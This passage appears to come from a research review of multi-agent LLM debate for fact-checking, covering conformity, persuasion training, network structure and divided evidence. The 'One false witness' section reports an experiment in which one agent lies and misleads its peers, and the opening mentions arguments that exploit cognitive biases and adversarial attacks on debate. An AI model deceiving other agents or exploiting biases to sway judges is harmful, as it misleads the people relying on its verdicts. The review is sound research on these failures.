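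Their debaters also relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely appealed to emotion, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well debate withstands rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that arguments designed to exploit cognitive biases shifted people's judgements towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. *Debate to Deceive* (2026) examines deliberate attacks on AI fact-checking through adversarial debate.

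*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they already held. This may give true claims an advantage, but only when the model's beliefs are correct. A model whose training data ended before a figure changed might argue most persuasively for the outdated figure.

### Too much resistance

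An agent that never changed its verdict would be immune to all these influences, but it would also ignore a peer that had found the decisive passage. A discussion among such agents would be no better than a vote and would use more computation. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) therefore measures two rates. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it adopts a correct answer from its peers after starting with a wrong one.

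Nearly every remedy tested raised agents' resistance to wrong peers only by lowering their receptivity to correct ones. The strongest published method, which asks the model to reflect, raised resistance by 7.9 points on MMLU exam questions but lowered receptivity by 15.3. If every correct agent faced wrong peers and every wrong agent faced correct ones, this method would improve overall accuracy only for a model that started with more than about 66% of its answers right. By that rough measure, it would slightly lower GPT-4o's accuracy on AVeriTeC with retrieved evidence and raise it with annotated evidence.

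Reasoning was the one exception. In MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer itself, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, but on two harder sets of questions, GPQA and SimpleQA, it involved the same trade-off as the other methods. Checking a claim against complete evidence is arguably closer to the MMLU case, because the answer can be worked out from the passages, but Hussain and Nielbo didn't test claim checking. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* reports a less favourable result, with step-by-step reasoning reducing switches in both directions. If the reasoning supported an early mistake, the model might keep its wrong answer even when every peer was right.

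More capable models may also be less likely to accept corrections. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.7% of valid corrections on MMLU-Pro, while GPT-4o accepted 85.3%. One suggested reason is that large models rely more on what they learned in training.

### Training models to accept and resist persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) made an early attempt to teach both skills with Persuasion-Balanced Training, which they introduced in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They began by having two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies. The persuader's replies appealed to logic, emotion or its own credibility, and the listener's replies accepted or resisted the persuader's argument. Each reply led to further replies, so the conversation branched until the models agreed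 or had taken four turns.

The method then gives each reply a score:

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′)

Here correct(y) is 1 if the reply y contains the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies y′ that follow it. In one example, the question is which singer recorded three James Bond themes, and a listener that has correctly answered Shirley Bassey hears an argument for Paul McCartney. If it resists, its reply scores 3, with one point for being correct and one for each of two later replies that are also correct. If it gives in, the conversation ends with a score of 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring reply.

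In other conversations, the listener starts with the wrong answer, so changing its mind earns the higher score. Examples of good resistance were more common than examples of good changes of mind, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues removed some to balance the two. Models trained only to resist did well on tests of misinformation but also rejected good corrections. Balanced training raised three models' average accuracy on a mixture of good and bad persuasion from 48.9% to 63.9%.

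It also made pairs of models less sensitive to which model spoke first, a problem Ji also found in the GPT-5.5 panel. Before training, a pair of Llama-3.1-70B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.7 points of accuracy when the wrong model spoke first. Training largely removed this difference and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

The trained models decided whether to switch mainly by comparing how plausible they found the two answers, not by how confident the messages sounded. That makes sense for trivia, where a model has only its own knowledge to use. In claim checking, though, the evidence may support a verdict the model finds implausible. Training for claim checking would need examples in which the documents determine which answer is right, such as those in VitaminC.

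Later tests show that it is hard to train models to accept valid corrections and still resist unsupported pressure. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) reports that rewarding models for correct answers in reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy among peers but made the models relatively less robust to social influence. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) compared training methods on 800 clinical questions, giving models valid evidence when they were wrong and pressure without evidence when they were right. With one method, DuET-PD, a model accepted 98.0% of the valid corrections, but its overall score, which also required it to keep correct answers under pressure, was only 35.7%.

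## Who hears whom, and who holds which evidence

Training changes how an agent responds to its peers' messages. A designer can also choose which messages each agent receives and which documents it reads before the discussion starts. Suppose seven agents check the claim about Nigeria's urban population, and only one has noticed that the 36% figure dates from 2008. Which agents receive each other's messages determines how soon the others learn about the date, and how many wrong verdicts that one agent hears in the meantime.

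### Four networks

In a star, six outer agents each send a verdict to a central agent, the hub, which decides for the group. The outer agents never hear one another. In a hierarchy of seven, four agents report to two intermediate agents, which report to one at the top. In a ring, each agent exchanges messages only with its two neighbors, usually over several rounds. In a complete network, every agent reads every other agent's messages, as in Du and colleagues' original procedure.

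The 2008 date would reach the hub of a star in one step, and everyone in a complete network after one round. In a ring of seven, the farthest agents are three steps from the one that noticed the date, so two others have to repeat it before it reaches them. A wrong argument spreads just as slowly in a ring, so the agent that noticed the date has more time before the whole group opposes it.

### Weighing an agent's own verdict against its neighbours'

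Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, turn conformity into a number that an experimenter can set. Each agent i gives a verdict y, which is 0 for "true" and 1 for "false", and a confidence p between 0 and 1. A program then computes a score:

sᵢ = (α·pᵢ·yᵢ + (1 − α) × Σ pⱼ·yⱼ) / (α·pᵢ + (1 − α) × Σ pⱼ)

The sums cover the agent's neighbours j. The score depends only on the neighbours if α is 0 and only on the agent's own verdict if α is 1. The agent's new verdict is "false" if the score is at least 0.5 and "true" otherwise.

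Suppose an agent says "true" with a confidence of 0.8, and its two neighbours say "false" with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. At α = 0.5, the score is 0.75/1.15, or 0.65, so the agent switches to "false". At α = 0.75, the score is 0.375/0.975, or 0.38, so the agent keeps its verdict of "true".

The rule adds up the neighbours' confidences instead of averaging them, so the same α allows more conformity in a denser network. If all agents are equally confident and α is 0.75, an agent's own verdict has 60% of the weight in a ring but only 33% in a complete network of seven. Five of its six neighbours can outvote it in the complete network, but its two neighbours in the ring can't. The rule also relies on the agents' own confidence ratings, which were a poor guide to correctness in Ji's GPT-5.5 panel.

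### Seven agents and 448 Snopes claims

Han and colleagues tested the rule on Snopes25, a set of 448 claims that some of them also used to test ED2D. Seven agents, all running on the same model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B), judged each claim true or false. The star and the hierarchy had one round, while the ring and the complete network had up to ten. The table shows the group's percentage accuracy with GPT-4o and the average number of rounds before all seven agreed.

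| α | Star | Hierarchy | Ring | Complete | Rounds, ring | Rounds, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 68 | 70 | 74 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 72 | 73 | 77 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 82 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 78 | 79 | 85 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 77 | 75 | 78 | 80 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

A single GPT-4o agent scored 70%, and always answering "false" would score 56%. The other two models showed the same pattern. Han and colleagues also tried rings with three to five neighbours per agent. In all 21 combinations of model and network, accuracy was highest at α = 0.75 and fell by 1 to 5 points at α = 1. They report standard errors under 9 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance. They don't report the accuracy of a vote among seven separate answers, which might have done as well as the networks.

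At α = 1, the rule gives the neighbours no weight, so agents should keep their first verdicts, yet they agreed sooner than at any other setting. The prompt probably explains this, because it shows every agent its neighbours' verdicts, confidences and reasons whatever α is, and asks for its current view. The agents could therefore conform before the program applied the rule. The best setting might be different in a system that hid the neighbours' messages.

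Agents in denser networks agreed sooner and were usually more accurate, but they also made more errors with high confidence. In one example, seven agents in a complete network judged the false claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. At the start, four agents correctly said "false" and three said "true", all with confidences between 0.55 and 0.63. By the third round, all seven said "true", with confidences between 0.71 and 0.80. They had adopted the explanation that spiders run to the nearest cover, which may be a person.

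A vote before the discussion would have given the right verdict. The α rule can't have caused the mistake by itself, because it would leave every "false" unchanged at any value of α if applied to the agents' first verdicts and confidences. The agents must have changed their judgements after reading about the nearest-cover theory, so a different α might not have prevented the mistake.

In the hierarchy, the model at the top mattered more than the models below it. Accuracy was 82% with GPT-4o at the top and the weaker GPT-3.5 in one of the two branches, but 77% with GPT-3.5 at the top and GPT-4o in one branch. The top agent also agreed more often with the branch that ran on its own model. Han and colleagues see this as a bias towards similar reasoning, but copies of one model would often agree even without exchanging messages.

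These agents relied on their own knowledge and a background profile of the claim generated by a language model, with no annotated evidence to read. Even so, the complete GPT-4o network scored 85%, higher than the 77.9% that ED2D scored on the same claims using Wikipedia. It may therefore be possible to judge many of the claims by how plausible they sound. That makes the experiment weak evidence about how a network would handle documents, especially if different agents held different ones.

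### When the answer needs facts that only one agent holds

Psychologists study divided information with the hidden-profile test, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Everyone in a group knows some facts that favour a wrong option. Each member also knows something the others don't, but members are not told which facts are private. The group can find the right answer only by combining these private facts.

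Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the test for language models. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

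On three such tasks, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after 15 rounds. An agent that had all the facts from the start was right 73.3% of the time, so discussion closed about 31% of the gap between partial and full information. Groups of people went from 12.5% to 38.5%, and people who had all the facts were right 60.4% of the time, so discussion closed about 54% of the gap for them.

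Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups answered correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with full information did so 80.7% of the time. The best group, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Accuracy before discussion was low partly by design, because the researchers generated most of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents nearly always failed with partial information. But they didn't select tasks for failure after discussion.

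The agents could use the facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Without this, the agents did badly because they didn't realise what the others lacked and settled on an option before the decisive facts came out. Prompting them to share all their information raised accuracy to only 46.7% on the three original tasks.

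Agents did better with a structured exchange. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0%, although the agents weren't told that their information differed. Longer ordinary discussion didn't help, and accuracy on the original tasks was lower after 20 rounds (13.3%) than after 15.

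A panel checking the Nigerian claim would face a hidden profile if every agent had the document with the 36% figure but only one had the newer document. That agent might not mention the newer figure if it assumed the others had seen it.

### Facts that disappear during a discussion

A fact that an agent mentions may still disappear from the discussion later. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual facts through discussions of 1,044 news stories and 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit. GPT-5 split the background of each case into short factual statements and marked as important those that could affect a judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned position, wrote a post, and updated it over three rounds. The table shows the percentage of important facts from the news stories that still appeared in at least one agent's post.

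| Model | Complete network, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Chain, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9 | 43.5 | 32.2 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.9 | 72.7 | 64.8 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 92.4 | 80.0 | 71.5 | 70.9 |

A chain is a ring with one link missing, so the agents at its ends have only one neighbour. Agents in a chain kept slightly fewer facts than agents in the complete network, but the choice of model made a much larger difference.

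Repeated rewriting alone could lose facts, so Wan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 agents revise their posts without seeing anyone else's. The share of important facts in these agents' posts fell by 19.2 percentage points, compared with 67.8 in the complete network, so most of the loss in that network came from exchanging posts.

The lost facts tended to be more specific than the retained ones. On a scale from 1 for fine detail to 5 for broad summary, GPT-5 rated the lost facts 2.33 on average and the retained facts 2.73. A detail such as "the figure is from 2008" could disappear this way, leaving a general statement that sources disagree about Nigeria's urban population. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining in the posts after the first round would give a misleading picture of 33.9% of the news stories, rising to 58.4% after the third.

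Wan and colleagues also tested a panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents. It kept 59.8% of the important facts after three rounds, and they interpret this as a sign that mixing models slows the loss. But complete networks of only Gemini or only Qwen agents each kept more than that, so replacing the GPT-4.1 agents might have helped more than mixing models.

The losses were permanent because, after writing their first posts, agents saw only their own last post and their neighbours' posts, not the original facts. In most claim-checking systems, the evidence stays in every agent's prompt, so an agent can find a date again even if nobody has mentioned it for two rounds. The risk of permanent loss is greater when only one agent has each document, or when a judge reads the debate without the evidence.

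### One false witness

Discussion can also spread a false statement. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), five agents had to locate an object after it had been moved three to five times. Each agent saw only some of the moves, but together they saw enough to determine the final location. They read one another's testimony, discussed it for three rounds, and could answer "unknown". The experiment used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, with little or no reasoning before each answer.

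Two agents in every story had seen the last move. In half the runs, one of them gave a false account, for example by inventing another move. The researchers counted a group as correct if at least three of the other four agents named the true location. Groups were correct in 72.50% of the 360 runs in which everyone was honest and in 14.17% of the runs in which one agent lied. In roughly 40% of the runs with a liar, a majority settled on the false location, and most of the rest ended without a majority for any location.

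The three agents that hadn't seen the last move heard both the honest and the false account, and they referred to both witnesses about equally often. But by the end, they endorsed the false account in 70.7% of their statements and the honest one in only 25.4%. Removing the lying witness after it had testified didn't solve the problem. With GPT-5.5, groups found the true location in 93 of 120 stories when the key witness left without testifying, but in only 37 when it gave false testimony and then left.

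The fall from 72.50% to 14.17% overstates the failure, though. The agents knew that one of them might be unreliable, and when two witnesses contradicted each other, either could have been right. "Unknown" was therefore a reasonable answer, and only majorities for the false location were clearly mistakes. When Yan and colleagues added three observers with no information of their own to the GPT-5.5 groups, these wrong majorities fell by 90%, but correct majorities also became rarer.

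Agents on a fact-checking panel have an advantage over these witnesses if they can open the documents their peers disagree about. If the documents are divided among the agents and they share only their arguments, each agent has to decide which peer to trust.

### Why exchanging verdicts isn't enough

The α rule combines only verdicts and confidences. When the evidence is divided among agents, these can leave out what the group needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly puts the probability of a match at 50%. Exchanging those probabilities tells the agents nothing new about whether the connectors match, which they could settle by exchanging the types.

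On 60 problems of this kind, mostly with small Qwen 3.5 models, combining the agents' probabilities with the best available formula gave 44 correct answers, while passing on the facts gave all 60. Probabilities were enough in another task, where agents had separate sensor readings of the same machine and each reading was useful on its own.

Some claims can be checked only by combining evidence from more than one document. For the claim about a film that "the star of Respiro" made with Tom Cruise, one agent might have a document that names the star and another a document that lists the film's cast. Both could reasonably answer "not enough evidence", and a vote would return that verdict even though the agents together had enough evidence to check the claim.

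An agent can receive a complete message and still miss the information it needs. In one test, an agent needed a single entry from another agent's table of 1,024. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases when it received the whole table, and in all 25 when it could ask for the entry first. It also found all 25 from the whole table when it was allowed to reason for longer.

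### Different documents, shared arguments

InfoDelphi is the most favourable example of deliberately dividing evidence among agents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the hidden-profile experiments, built it to forecast yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and describe it in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. Its three agents all see the half of the documents that best match the question's wording, and each remaining document goes to only one agent.

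Each agent writes a probability and an argument that cites its documents. In the second round, it receives the other agents' arguments and the full text of any document they cited, but not their probabilities. The system then averages the three new forecasts and moves the average towards 0.30, because the models tend to overestimate how likely events are.

The reason for dividing the documents is to make the agents' errors less alike, since panels that read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues treat each agent's error as a mixture of a part that comes from shared documents and a part that comes from private ones. If r is the weight of the shared part, the correlation between two agents' errors is

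r²σ²ₛ / (r²σ²ₛ + (1 − r)²σ²ₚ)

Here σ²ₛ and σ²ₚ are the variances of the shared and private errors. If the variances are equal, the correlation is 1 when everything is shared and 0.5 when r is 0.5. Real agents' errors would be more strongly correlated than this, because the agents run on the same model and their private documents cover the same topic.

The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini. PolyGym has 250 questions and FutureX has 231.

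| Method | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| The same forecast for every question, equal to the share that came true | 0.178 | 0.229 |
| One agent with all documents | 0.206 | 0.261 |
| Debate, all documents shared, forecasts visible | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Debate, all documents shared, forecasts hidden | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| InfoDelphi, before the final adjustment | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| InfoDelphi, after the final adjustment | 0.158 | 0.201 |

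InfoDelphi does better than an ordinary debate for different reasons on the two datasets. On PolyGym, hiding the forecasts accounts for the whole gain before the adjustment, and dividing the documents adds nothing. On FutureX, the gain comes from dividing the documents, and hiding the forecasts makes almost no difference.

The final adjustment also helps other methods. When Li and colleagues applied it to the ordinary debate, InfoDelphi's remaining lead on both datasets was small enough to be due to chance. Discussion added little on PolyGym, where averaging the agents' first forecasts gave 0.170.

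### One agent corrects two

In one case, the agents forecast whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "nervous" on *Saturday Night Live*. Two agents put the probability at 0.68 and 0.72, largely because Carpenter had used the word in a recent interview. The third put it at 0.22, arguing that any particular word is unlikely to come up in a short appearance. After reading the arguments, the first two lowered their forecasts to 0.28 and 0.24, while the third barely changed its forecast. Carpenter didn't say the word. An ordinary debate on the same question, with all the documents shared, ended at 0.68.

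Li and colleagues say that dividing the evidence helped one agent escape the interview's influence. But two agents cited the interview in the first round, and each private document went to only one agent, so the interview must have been among the shared documents. The third agent had it too and reasoned about it better. The case is better evidence for hiding forecasts than for dividing documents, because the two mistaken agents couldn't see that they were in the majority and had to respond to an argument.

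In another case, closer to claim checking, agents estimated the probability that Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by November 30, 2025. The question opened after the two men's summit on August 15. Two agents took reports of that summit as evidence of a new meeting and gave a probability of 0.97. The third gave 0.03 because its private documents described the summit as a past event, with nothing further scheduled. When the other two checked the dates in the cited documents, they dropped to 0.07 and 0.08. They had made the same kind of mistake as treating the 2008 figure for Nigeria as current, and a single agent with the right dates corrected it.

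Dividing documents among agents can't help when the documents all mislead in the same way. For a question about whether Starbucks would say "comparable sales" on an earnings call, the documents all used the company's phrase "comparable store sales", which didn't count. All three agents' estimates started at 0.94 or higher and stayed above 0.9 after the discussion.

### Dividing the evidence for a claim

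When one agent can easily read all the evidence, as with the eight or so short passages in the Tribunal study, dividing it could needlessly create a hidden profile. Dividing evidence is also less risky in forecasting than in claim checking. A forecast usually rests on many weak clues, so averaging several partial views can cancel errors, whereas a verdict may depend on one passage, and two agents that lack it can outvote the agent that has it.

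Sometimes the evidence is divided anyway, for example when agents use different search tools. Tool-MAD's debaters retrieve different documents but see only each other's answers. The results from InfoDelphi and the hidden-profile tests suggest sending the cited passages along with the answer, and withholding the verdict until the other agent has read them. Sending passages in their original wording also prevents dates from being lost in a summary and lets the receiving agent check quotations.

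None of these studies tested that on claims with annotated evidence. Chen, Tsai and Peng's health system comes close because it gives one debater the supporting articles and the other the refuting ones, but they compared debate with no debate rather than divided articles with shared ones. Han and colleagues varied the network but provided no evidence, and the experiments that did divide evidence used evacuation plans, moved objects, connectors and forecasts.

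A direct test could use one fixed set of retrieved passages per AVeriTeC claim. In some panels, every agent would read all the passages. In others, all the agents would read the same half, and the rest would be divided among them. Within each group, the agents would exchange verdicts alone, arguments alone, or arguments with the cited passages. Comparing the panels with a single agent that reads every passage, and with a vote among three such agents, would show whether the panels justified their extra computation. Claims on which an old document and a new one disagree would be the most informative, because the experimenter could give the new document to only one agent and check whether its date reached the others.
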